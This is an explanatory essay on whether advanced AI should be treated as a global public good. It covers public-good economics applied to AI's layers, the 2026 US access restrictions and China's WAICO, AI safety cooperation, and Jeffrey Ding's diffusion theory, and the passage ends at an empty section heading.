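# Advanced AI as a Global Public Good: Invention, Diffusion and the Frontier Lead

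## The dispute and the terms it uses

A global public good is something that people in every country can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Climate stability and scientific knowledge are common examples. United Nations officials have applied versions of the phrase to artificial intelligence since 2020, and China's leaders have done so since 2025. The phrase has become part of a disagreement between governments about where the benefits of advanced AI come from. One view is that they come mostly from wide adoption, so countries should share AI across borders. The other is that the country with the most capable systems gains most and should protect its lead.

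Two events in the summer of 2026 show how far apart the resulting policies can be. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

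### The terms

Invention here means creating a new capability, mostly by training a more capable AI model. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular productive use across firms, sectors and countries. If a laboratory trains the first model that reads chest X-rays as reliably as a radiologist, that is an invention. Diffusion happens over the following years, as hospitals in Nairobi as well as Boston buy the software, connect it to their patient records, retrain their staff and come to depend on it. A doctor trying the model once out of curiosity does not count as diffusion.

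The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, which in June 2026 included Mythos 5. A frontier lead is how far one country's best systems are ahead of another's, measured in time or capability. If a developer in one country releases a model in January and no developer in the other country matches it until September, the lead is eight months.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the very large set of numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt it. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) notes that anybody with an internet connection can download the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train models and users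 need to run them. A clinic that downloads an open-weight model for free still has to find a server and the power for it.

An export control is a law by which a state forbids or licenses the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. For example, a chip maker may need a licence before it ships processors to a particular country. The Commerce Department's June order extended such controls to mere access to a model, requiring a licence even for Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, describes the order as unprecedented for that reason. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

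Much of the economic argument depends on the remaining term, general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed that whole eras of growth depend on a few key technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. In their account, such a technology has three properties. It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input. It has inherent potential for technical improvement. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that an advance in the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. The electric motor has all three properties, since factories, railways and households used it, engineers kept making it smaller and cheaper, and each improvement made it worthwhile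 to invent other things, from the power drill to the refrigerator.

### The case for sharing and the case for leading

The argument for sharing starts from that third property. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a new model produces little by itself. The gains appear when hospitals, farms, banks and ministries reorganise their work around it and invent uses that its makers did not foresee. Much of the knowledge this requires is local. A developer in California does not know how a district clinic in Laos keeps its records. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it, so leaving a country out denies it these gains and saves the others little. Wide use also helps the inventors, since every new application enlarges the market for the next improvement. A government that keeps its best systems at home would therefore collect only a fraction of what they could yield.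 The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about national power. In his diffusion theory, a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model also raises a problem for this side. They expected "too little, too late" innovation in both sectors when inventors and users deal with each other only through arm's-length market transactions, because each sector's inventions raise the value of the other's and neither can collect the full return on its own. Sharing does not correct the shortfall among inventors, and it may worsen it if it reduces what they earn.

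Defenders of a lead can accept all of this. Their argument is strongest when they grant that most uses of AI are ordinary and beneficial, and focus on the exceptions. Some capabilities are valuable because a rival lacks them. A system that finds unknown software flaws lets its owner repair their own networks or break into other people's, but this advantage shrinks once everyone has such a system. AI also speeds up research, possibly including research on AI, so a small lead today might become a large one later. Sharing is hard to undo because no one can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even a model kept on its developer's servers can leak some of its ability through distillation, a common practice in which a smaller model learns from a more capable one. Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, notes that Anthropic has accused several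 Chinese companies of using distillation to narrow the gap. On this argument, the leader can still get much of the benefit of diffusion without giving up control, by selling access to foreigners on its own terms. Zhang quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us."

Both sides accept that someone has to invent a capability before anyone can adopt it, and that using it creates value. They disagree about how much of AI's value depends on rivals not having it, and how long a lead lasts before competitors catch up. They also disagree about whether access on the leader's terms delivers most of what open access would, or whether the fear of a sudden cut-off keeps foreign firms from building on it. The June order bears on this last question, since the customers who lost Fable 5 had no warning. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21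 p.m. and had to disable both models for all its customers, including Americans.

### Two governments, each with both positions

Zhang, a research associate at the Institute for China-America Studies, writes that the emerging American approach begins with security and the Chinese approach with development. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, draws a similar contrast in how the two measure progress. Washington looks at computing scale, market capitalisation and benchmark results, while Beijing looks at how deeply AI has entered public services and industry. Assigning one position to each capital may nevertheless be too simple.

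These descriptions fairly capture what each government emphasizes, but they leave out half of its policy. The Next Web reports that the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 supported the spread of American technology overseas. At the G7 summit of June 2026, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. A government that cared only about keeping its lead would do neither. American officials want the world to adopt AI, as long as it is American and Washington can decide who gets the most capable systems.

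On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping called for both sharing AI and leading in it in a speech to a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said that AI can be an international public good and that China should help countries of the Global South to build up their technological capabilities. He also set out how to "win superiority in the field of AI" through breakthroughs in basic theory, mastery of high-end chips and foundational software, and support from fiscal policy, taxation and government procurement. This programme puts public money behind a push to the frontier, but it is not quite a programme of national champions. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech argued that Chinese policy after the release of ChatGPT had favoured market reform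 and wider access to compute and data over concentrating resources on a few handpicked firms. Chinese companies still compete hard at the frontier, as Zhang observes, even while many of them publish their weights and sell cheaply.

Turbov rejects the two-player picture. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD and the African Union, expecting a split along geopolitical lines. He reports that the documents instead converge on aims such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, and disagree mostly about method. Policy documents record stated aims, which are easier to agree on than who gets access to a frontier model, so the finding does not show that the dispute is unimportant. It does suggest that most governments are not involved in it in the way the two largest are. In Zhang's reading,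 most developing economies want affordable tools, infrastructure and investment, and the freedom to take them from both.

### Three claims that speakers run together

People who call AI a global public good may be making any of three claims. The economic claim is that AI has the properties economists use to define a public good. The moral claim is that those who have AI ought to share it. The comparative claim is that sharing AI would produce more benefit than leading in it.

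The economic claim goes back to a theory of public expenditure that Paul Samuelson published in 1954. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a research report from the United Nations University, sets out the two tests that economists derive from it. A good is non-rival if one person's use does not reduce what is left for others, and excludable if its owner can stop people from using it. A public good is non-rival and non-excludable, like street lighting. A club good is non-rival but excludable, like an encrypted television channel. Rivalry and excludability are matters of degree, and neither depends on whether the good benefits people, who owns it, or what anyone deserves.

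For that reason, either the economic claim or the moral one can hold without the other. A recipe for a nerve agent is non-rival, and once it is published hardly anyone can be kept from it, but it would be odd to infer a duty to circulate it. Vaccine doses are rival and excludable, since each dose can be used only once and a clinic can turn people away, yet many people believe that rich countries should share them in an epidemic. Someone might similarly think that fairness requires sharing AI, even if sharing lowered the total benefit.

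The comparative claim must specify whose benefit counts, which speakers often fail to do. A finance minister could accept that open release of a model would add more to world output than an exclusive lead would, and still refuse because her own citizens, to whom she answers, would do better with the lead. She and an advocate of sharing would have no factual disagreement. The comparison also doesn't depend on how economists classify the good. Chips are rival and excludable, yet selling them widely might produce more than hoarding them. A method for breaking an enemy's codes is non-rival, but it is worth most to the state that keeps it secret. An argument about AI policy therefore needs separate support for each claim it uses.

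### How "public good" entered official language on AI

The phrase entered the debate through software. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. The concept of "digital public goods" came out of the panel's work, and its 2019 report led to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that certifies open technologies.

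Guterres followed with a roadmap on 11 June 2020, an early official use of the phrase for AI. The summary on the web page for the UN's *Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* lists "open AI models" among digital public goods, along with open-source software, data, standards and content. It also includes the conditions that these goods should respect privacy, do no harm and help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Samuelson's definition has no such conditions. From the start, the UN's term combined a description of certain goods with a view of what they should be for.

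Member states took up the wording in a General Assembly resolution, quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *A UN resolution in favor of ICTs for Sustainable Development*, that included "open artificial intelligence models" among digital public goods. In 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future, committing themselves to develop and disseminate such models by 2030.

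Xi's speech of April 2025 widened the subject from the *open* models of the UN texts to AI in general. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls AI an "international public good", while China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) has "global public good". In April Xi said that AI "can" be such a good, but *Global cooperation in AI highlighted* (Cao, Tan and Deng, 2025) reports him saying in September 2025, as an industry fair opened in Chongqing, that it "should be" one. One verb in an English report is thin evidence of a change in policy, but "should be" expresses a duty, whereas "can be" describes only a possibility.

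Official practice has changed more slowly than official language. The Alliance updated its standard for AI systems in 2025, and Stinckwich and colleagues found very few AI systems with even tentative approval. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, wrote in the foreword to their June 2026 report that no AI system had yet been formally recognised as a digital public good. He attributed part of the difficulty to the word "open", which describes a system's licence, whereas he uses "public good" to describe who benefits. A model can be free to download and still be useless to people who lack the data, computers or expertise to run it.

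## Which parts of AI are public goods

A model that anyone can download but few can run is hard to classify as a whole, because the file and the computing power needed to run it are different goods. Testing whether AI is a public good in the economic sense therefore requires checking whether each part is rival and whether someone can exclude others from using it.

### The test and the four kinds of good

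The modern definition of a public good has two parts, non-rivalry and non-excludability. Paul Samuelson supplied the first in a 1954 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes his description of a collective consumption good, where each person's use "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good". According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Richard Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both properties, in 1969. The four-way table of goods in most textbooks comes from a book that Musgrave co-wrote in 1973.

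| | Someone can exclude others | Nobody can easily exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film on a streaming service | Public good: street lighting |

Non-rivalry matters because turning someone away from a non-rival good wastes a benefit that would have cost nothing to provide. Non-excludability matters because it makes a good hard to fund. Musgrave explained why in a 1939 footnote, which Desmarais-Tremblay considers the first clear account of free riding in English. When many people fund a service, one person can pay less and still enjoy it, because the supply barely changes. If everyone does this, the service shrinks. A club good avoids the funding problem because members have to pay, but the club turns away people it could have served for almost nothing.

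Few goods meet both criteria completely. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* describes the orthodox definition as "highly restrictive". A toll road, for example, becomes rival at rush hour, and several parts of AI also become rival when demand is high.

### The layers of AI

| Layer | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Who can exclude whom | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
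| Published research | No | Hardly anyone, once a paper is free online; a journal can exclude non-subscribers | Laboratories keep their findings secret |
| Closed model weights | No | The developer can exclude everyone else | Theft, a leak or a decision to publish |
| Open model weights | No | Hardly anyone, though licence terms may restrict some users | The developer keeps its next version closed |
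| Paid access to a hosted model | Only at busy times | The company can exclude customers, and its government can order it to | More chips, or a model that needs fewer |
| Compute | Yes | The owner can exclude other users, and states can block exports of chips | Public funding can change who gets access, but the chips remain rival |
| Data | No | The holder can exclude others through secrecy, licences or privacy law; hardly anyone can for freely licensed data | The holder publishes the data or grants controlled access |
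| Engineering skill | Yes, for an engineer's time | Employers by contract, states through visas | Training more engineers and writing good manuals |
| Knowledge of how to make systems safe | No | Whoever discovers a method, until they publish it | The method also makes systems more capable, so its owner withholds it |

Research is the clearest public good on the list, but only because researchers publish it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that free preprints have been the norm in AI safety research. That norm can lapse, and an expert whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed for their assessment of AI systems as digital public goods worried that science was moving into private laboratories and could end in "a privatization of the knowledge". A finding that a company keeps to itself is a club good, because it is still non-rival but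 the company can exclude others from using it.

Open weights are harder to restrict than their licences suggest. The licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, sets naming conditions and requires very large platforms to seek separate permission. The expert who worried about privatized knowledge also doubted that traditional open-source licences for weights could be enforced worldwide, because copyright law may not cover weights. Meta's terms could be hard to enforce for the same reason.

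Openness also covers much more than weights. The Model Openness Framework, a classification that Stinckwich and colleagues recommend, lists 17 components that a developer can release, including training code, training data and evaluation results. Someone with only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on. The training code and data may therefore remain club goods after the model has become a public good.

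Data is non-rival, but people often have good reasons for excluding others from it. A hospital that shares a copy of its records still has them, but its patients lose some privacy. Some dataset licences set different conditions for users in rich and poor countries, to stop outsiders from profiting at the expense of the communities that supplied the data.

For many languages and places, nobody has collected the data at all. Most clinical datasets for AI come from a few high-income settings, chiefly the United States and China. One policymaker told Stinckwich and colleagues that knowledge of Pacific island languages with only a few thousand speakers has "basically no market value". The market is tiny, and a firm that published such data could not charge later users for it. On Musgrave's argument, voluntary funding will fall short in cases like this.

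Skill is partly like compute, because an engineer who spends a day adapting a bank's model cannot spend that day on a clinic's. She can teach a colleague without losing what she knows, but teaching takes hours, so skill is much slower to copy than a file.

### Copying a model and running it

Copying a model can cost far less than running it. Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes. The weights then fill one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk and takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. A health ministry can copy the file without changing the original, and ten more ministries can copy it without affecting the first.

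Suppose the ministry offers the model to ten million people. If one user in fifty is waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, the system must handle 200,000 requests at once. If a server with eight chips can handle 100 requests at a time, the ministry needs 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $768,000 a day, or about eight cents per user, and roughly $280 million a year.

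Nobody else can use those chips at that moment, so the next user or someone else has to wait. At four in the morning many of the chips are idle, and an extra user doesn't make anyone else wait. If engineers halved the computing that each answer needs, the ministry could manage with 8,000 chips, which would reduce rivalry but not eliminate it.

A closed model is therefore a club good. Its weights are non-rival, but its developer decides who may use them, and users compete for capacity at busy times. The developer's government may also restrict access, as Anthropic's did in June 2026 when its order cut off the company's customers. An open model's weights come close to a pure public good, but using them takes chips, electricity and skilled people, all of which are rival, so publishing a model most helps those who already have these resources. Stinckwich and colleagues similarly warn, based on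 their interviews, that without shared compute and local expertise, openness can reproduce dependency instead of reducing it.

### Best shot, summation and weakest link

Who should contribute to a public good depends on how contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways they can combine, and Scott Barrett, another economist, later applied the distinction to global public goods.

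A best-shot good is available to everyone at the level set by the largest single contribution, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine formula that the whole world can use. A summation good depends on the sum of all contributions, as with cuts in carbon emissions. A weakest-link good is limited by the smallest contribution, just as a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

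Suppose countries A, B and C contribute 8, 3 and 1 units of effort. The table shows how much of the good everyone enjoys, and how that changes when one country adds a unit.

| | Best shot (the maximum) | Summation (the total) | Weakest link (the minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| A adds one unit | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| B adds one unit | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| C adds one unit | 8 | 13 | 2 |

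Invention is closest to a best-shot good. Once one team has trained a model that detects tuberculosis reliably, a second team's equally good model adds little beyond competition and a check on the first. Those who cooperate on invention should therefore concentrate money and talent on a few strong attempts and agree in advance how the result will spread. Blomquist and colleagues recommend this approach for some technical safety problems, such as formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified.

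But the arithmetic rests on the assumption that A shares its result. If A keeps the model closed, only A and its chosen customers benefit from the best shot, and B has a reason to repeat the work. Much of the dispute over whether to share AI or keep a lead is about this assumption.

Adoption capacity is mostly a summation good, because each clinic with trained staff and each dataset in a local language adds to the total. A cannot supply it for everyone, however capable its models are. A country keeps much of the gain from its own clinics, so it is less tempted to free-ride than it is with emissions. The temptation is stronger for things that help everyone, such as shared tools, translated datasets and reports of errors. Cooperation here means dividing money among many places according to where it adds most, and agreeing on who pays what share.

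Security often depends on the weakest link. If a developer stores copies of a closed model in five countries, a thief will try the least protected data centre. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to unsafe development, which they compare to disease. Health authorities must watch for disease everywhere because an outbreak in one place can cross borders. In such cases, the useful forms of cooperation are minimum standards, inspection and help for whoever is furthest behind, because extra effort by anyone else achieves nothing.

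This reasoning supports both keeping the club small and helping countries outside it. Each new partner with a copy of the weights is another link that can fail, but an accident in a country outside the club can still harm everyone. Some security work also belongs in another category. One team can find a software flaw and write the repair for the whole world, but every network then has to install it.

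Safety standards are also hard to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat common standards for assessing AI systems as a summation good, which requires many countries to work together. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to wherever the rules are lightest. If one lax country can undo the work of the others, safety standards are also a weakest-link good.

### AI safety as a global public good

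The Oxford paper has sixteen authors, from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It responds to a series of international statements. In Venice in September 2024, for example, leading scientists from China and the West called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues compare four such statements from that year and find that each refers to a different good. The Venice scientists meant technical safety measures. Of the other statements, one emphasised scientific knowledge, another the ability to govern AI, and the third a mixture of these with development infrastructure.

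*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good: Invention, Diffusion and the Frontier Lead* distinguishes the good itself, a world in which AI systems are reliable and under control, from the tools for providing it. No country can be excluded from the benefit of an avoided disaster, and one country's safety does not reduce another's. Among the tools, a testing method is non-rival, but its owner can keep it private. The experts and chips needed to apply it are rival. A government can therefore call safety a global public good and still restrict most of what produces it.

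The authors expect companies to spend too little on safety, because a developer bears the full cost of a precaution while the benefits go largely to others. They identify a possible exception in what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. A leading state might pay for safety research and enforce strict standards because it would suffer from an accident itself. This is a serious argument for a frontier lead, since it does not rely on the leader's generosity. The authors add that states acting alone may also provoke each other into racing, which would reduce the safety they produce.

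Sharing safety methods is difficult because some of them also make AI more capable, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They regard incident procedures, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms as separable from capability, but see much research on alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as closely tied to it. They warn that better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could enable riskier applications, yet later list interpretability tools among the work that might be credibly separated from capability. Because the line is hard to draw, a government that wants to withhold a method will often be able to argue that sharing it would advance capability, and outsiders will struggle to judge whether the argument is sincere. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing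 methods without sensitive technical details.

The paper also takes seriously the objection that the phrase "global public good" spreads responsibility too thinly. If safety is everyone's concern, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid blame. Developing countries also worry, as they have in climate negotiations, that common rules will slow their growth to deal with a problem others created. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much safety work goes undone, but it is useful for showing which parts of the problem governments could share without giving away capability.

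### Does the Digital Public Goods Standard fit AI?

The Digital Public Goods Alliance uses a different test. Its Standard has nine indicators. An applicant must show:

- relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals
- an approved open licence
- clear ownership
- independence from closed components
- documentation
- a way to extract data that is not personal
- compliance with privacy and other laws
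- use of open standards and best practices
- a design that anticipates and prevents harm

At the beginning of 2026 the Alliance's registry contained 241 verified goods. In an assessment commissioned by the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich and colleagues try to explain why the registry includes almost no AI. They held an expert workshop, reviewed existing policies and literature, interviewed 20 specialists and surveyed 37 people from several sectors and regions.

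They conclude that the Standard's principles suit AI but that its procedures, designed mainly for ordinary software and data, do not yet. Training data often has unclear origins or legal restrictions. Reading an AI system's source code does not reveal how it will behave. Most harm also occurs when a system is used, after the Alliance has assessed it.

A working group convened by the Alliance and UNICEF recommended a yes-or-no test for openness, based on a definition that the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024. That definition requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The group would accept samples, synthetic data or controlled access where a developer cannot release everything. Stinckwich and colleagues think a yes-or-no test may still exclude useful systems, such as those trained on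 sensitive data. They would instead describe degrees of openness and add evidence on who benefits, what has gone wrong and who is responsible for fixing it.

The survey respondents gave their highest rating, 4.70 out of 5, to free accessibility, meaning access without interference from third parties. They gave their lowest, 4.03, to being free of charge, though respondents from countries less ready for AI rated it considerably higher than the others. Ratings for "open-source" correlated negatively with ratings for public benefit, but with only 37 respondents, this could easily be an accident of who answered.

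The interviews give a better reason to think that openness and public benefit do not always go together. A policymaker from a developing country compared digital public goods to railways and water, which a government provides and guarantees. A technical specialist insisted that users of open-source systems must never need anyone's permission. A public utility would pay for the chips that users cannot afford, but it could also cut them off. An open release would remove that power, but users would have to find their own chips. None of the Standard's nine indicators covers how much compute a system needs.

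### Is "public good" a slogan?

Economists complained about the term "public good" long before anyone applied it to AI. Mishan, in *Favourable spillovers collective goods*, writes that it "misleads the beginner and has also misled economists", because it suggests whatever the state provides. He preferred "collective good" and insisted that the classification hold regardless of who owns or manages the good. On this view, a hosted model from which a company can cut off its customers is a club good, whichever country it is in and whatever the government calls it. The label may also have a commercial use, since a government that describes its companies' models as a gift to the world may be recruiting future customers for their cloud services. Stinckwich and colleagues have a related concern about "premature public-good claims", in which an open licence or a stated development goal takes the place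 of evidence that a system works and is safe.

Defenders of the phrase can reply that a good's place in the table is partly a political decision. According to the P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods*, goods often become private or public through deliberate policy choices. A state can buy a toll road and remove the booths, or fund a model on condition that the developer publishes the weights. Governments can also make goods less public, as Washington did when it restricted access to two commercial models by nationality.

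This reply is compatible with Mishan's point, because a policy can change which kind of good something is, and his functional test can then establish whether it has. But policy can change exclusion more easily than rivalry. A developer can publish a file in an afternoon, whereas removing the queue in the ministry example means paying for more chips year after year. A state can also open access only to what it controls. Laos cannot publish the weights of an American model, and a free service that a government runs for its own citizens is still closed to foreigners.

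The phrase "global public good" can express a commitment, and outsiders can check whether a government has kept it. They can ask whether the model weights are available and on what terms, who supplies compute to people who have none, and whether any government can still cut off access.

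## How adoption turns an invention into growth

A country can have free model weights, enough chips to run them and no fear of being cut off, and still gain little from AI if its firms and ministries go on working as before. Jeffrey Ding argues, in his Oxford doctoral thesis (Ding, 2021) and his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), that how countries adopt an invention largely decides which of them become rich and powerful.

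### Leading-sector theory and diffusion theory

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the view that a country rises by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The theory is plausible because a breakthrough creates an industry with few competitors, and a country whose firms enter first earns monopoly profits. Those profits pay for more research, while suppliers and skilled workers gather around the successful firms. By the time rivals have copied the product, the leader is selling the next one. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, which says that great powers have become hegemons through a near-monopoly on innovation in these industries.

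In Ding's diffusion theory, wide use of a general-purpose technology matters more. He contrasts the two theories on three dimensions.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough, while the new industry is growing fastest | Decades later, once many industries have reorganised around the technology |
| Which phase gives the advantage | Invention, if one country can keep the new industry to itself | Diffusion, because several countries have the invention but use it to different degrees |
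| How broadly growth spreads | A few industries account for most of it | Many industries each contribute a little |

In EIG's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding says that no country will have the only frontier firms in a field as broad as electricity or AI. If several countries have the technology, any lasting advantage has to come from how much each uses it. Every industry must work out its own uses for a general-purpose technology, which takes time, so the gains come late and then appear in many industries at once.

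The theories also recommend different kinds of education. To monopolise a new industry, a country needs to deepen its skills by training a small number of outstanding researchers and connecting them closely to the industry's firms. To spread a general-purpose technology, it needs to widen them, because someone has to adapt the technology in every place that uses it. Ding writes that "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors" matter most. Fifty brilliant researchers at two universities might train an excellent AI model, but they could not also connect it to the records of 5,000 hospitals, check its output in each one, and do the same for machine shops and insurers. That takes tens of thousands of people who know the technology moderately well and the local work very well.

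An engineering discipline also makes each of these people more useful. It turns methods that work into standard procedures, so a firm adapting a language model to its own documents can follow a known method instead of inventing one. The institutions that teach such methods have changed over time, from night lectures for British mechanics to computer science degrees.

### Britain, 1780–1840

Britain overtook the Netherlands and France during the First Industrial Revolution. Leading-sector theory attributes this to cotton. The spinning jenny and the water frame, both invented in the 1760s, transformed cotton spinning, and British production surged. But Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review in the IMF's magazine, reports that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in British productivity, industrial production and income per head. The timing also fits the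 theory poorly, because productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the inventions.

Ding instead attributes Britain's rise to the spread of iron machinery and the factory system through many industries. He argues that British inventors had no clear advantage, since France was also producing major breakthroughs. But Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics, as well as associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said his book covers only how technology produced Britain's rise, if technology was the main cause, and does not try to explain the rise as a whole.

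This case is stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than for Ding's theory. If cotton contributed little to overall growth, it cannot explain that growth. But the delay could have causes other than the one Ding proposes. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which would have slowed growth however well its mechanics were trained.

### The United States, 1870–1914, and the case of chemicals

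Before the First World War, the United States overtook Britain in productivity, while Germany had the most impressive new industry. German firms made about 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. An English chemist discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies hired many university chemists, gave them industrial laboratories and soon dominated the trade. The United States was so far from the scientific frontier that its best chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. According to leading-sector theory, Germany should have gained the most from chemistry.

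According to Ding, the United States gained more because Americans created the discipline of chemical engineering. A dye works, an oil refinery and a sugar factory make different things, but all heat, distil, filter and dry. American engineers began to teach these steps as subjects in themselves. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology started a course in chemical engineering in 1888, and in 1915 the consultant Arthur D. Little named the steps "unit operations". A graduate who understood distillation could work in any industry that used it. German firms relied more on research chemists working alongside mechanical engineers. This arrangement worked well for inventing new dyes but did less to spread chemical methods to other industries.

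The example shows clearly how a country can profit from science it does not lead. It explains less about the years before 1914, since Little named unit operations only after the period ended, and much of the benefit came later still. Ding explains the overtaking itself mainly by interchangeable manufacturing, in which machine tools cut parts so precisely that any part fits any copy of the product. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, another interview, he describes how this method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other devices. The land-grant universities, which American states set up with federal help, trained mechanical engineers across the country, so these skills were not confined to elite institutions.

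### Japan, 1960–2000

Japan is the most useful of the three cases because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership that did not occur. In the 1980s Japanese firms were winning world markets in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. A poll late in the decade found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union as a threat to national security. Japan had started at around 30% of American productivity and nearly closed the gap before it stalled. Ding puts the peak at about 90% in one interview and 95% in another, and at about 85% when he measures output per head.

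Ding's explanation is that American firms adopted computers more widely, including in services, where Japan was weak. Japan trained too few software engineers because its education ministry controlled the curriculum centrally and concentrated resources in a few centres of excellence. American universities could set up computer science courses as they saw fit, and American employers could also hire immigrants.

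In the *Asia Policy* roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang, a scholar of East Asian international relations, offers a different explanation. He argues that Japan's population was so much smaller than America's that its total output was never likely to catch up. He adds that the country became complacent, avoided reforms and grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that he measures power by size and efficiency together, and that Japan's total output did reach 71% of America's in the early 1990s. This answers Kang's point about population better than his point about reform. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stall. The stall may also have partly caused the slow computerisation, since firms that expect no growth have little reason to rebuild their offices around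 new machines.

The Soviet Union had a similar but more extreme weakness. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) compares the early postwar Soviet Union with the United States during the Second Industrial Revolution. Soviet science was very well funded and produced many doctorates, and the planned economy could concentrate on a single mission such as Sputnik, but it was poor at moving new methods from the laboratory into ordinary factories.

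### Why productivity lags behind invention

In all these cases, years passed between the invention and the growth. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compares computers with electric power. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

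A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but otherwise ran the same factory. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings and new habits, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait until it wore out.

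Official statistics can make the delay look worse than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, points out that adopting a general-purpose technology requires heavy investment in things that national accounts mostly miss, such as retraining and new procedures. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output, and ten of them stop production work for a year to redesign the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have been making something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, partly as a return on the previous year's uncounted work. On a graph, the measured line dips and then climbs, like a letter J. The paper estimates that counting such investment connected with computers and software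 raises American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

The J-curve makes weak early productivity figures hard to interpret, because they would appear both if firms were preparing for large gains and if the technology were a disappointment. Anyone who cites the J-curve in defence of AI should therefore be able to point to the investment firms are making, such as staff in retraining or departments that have changed their procedures.

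### Arriving early and being used little

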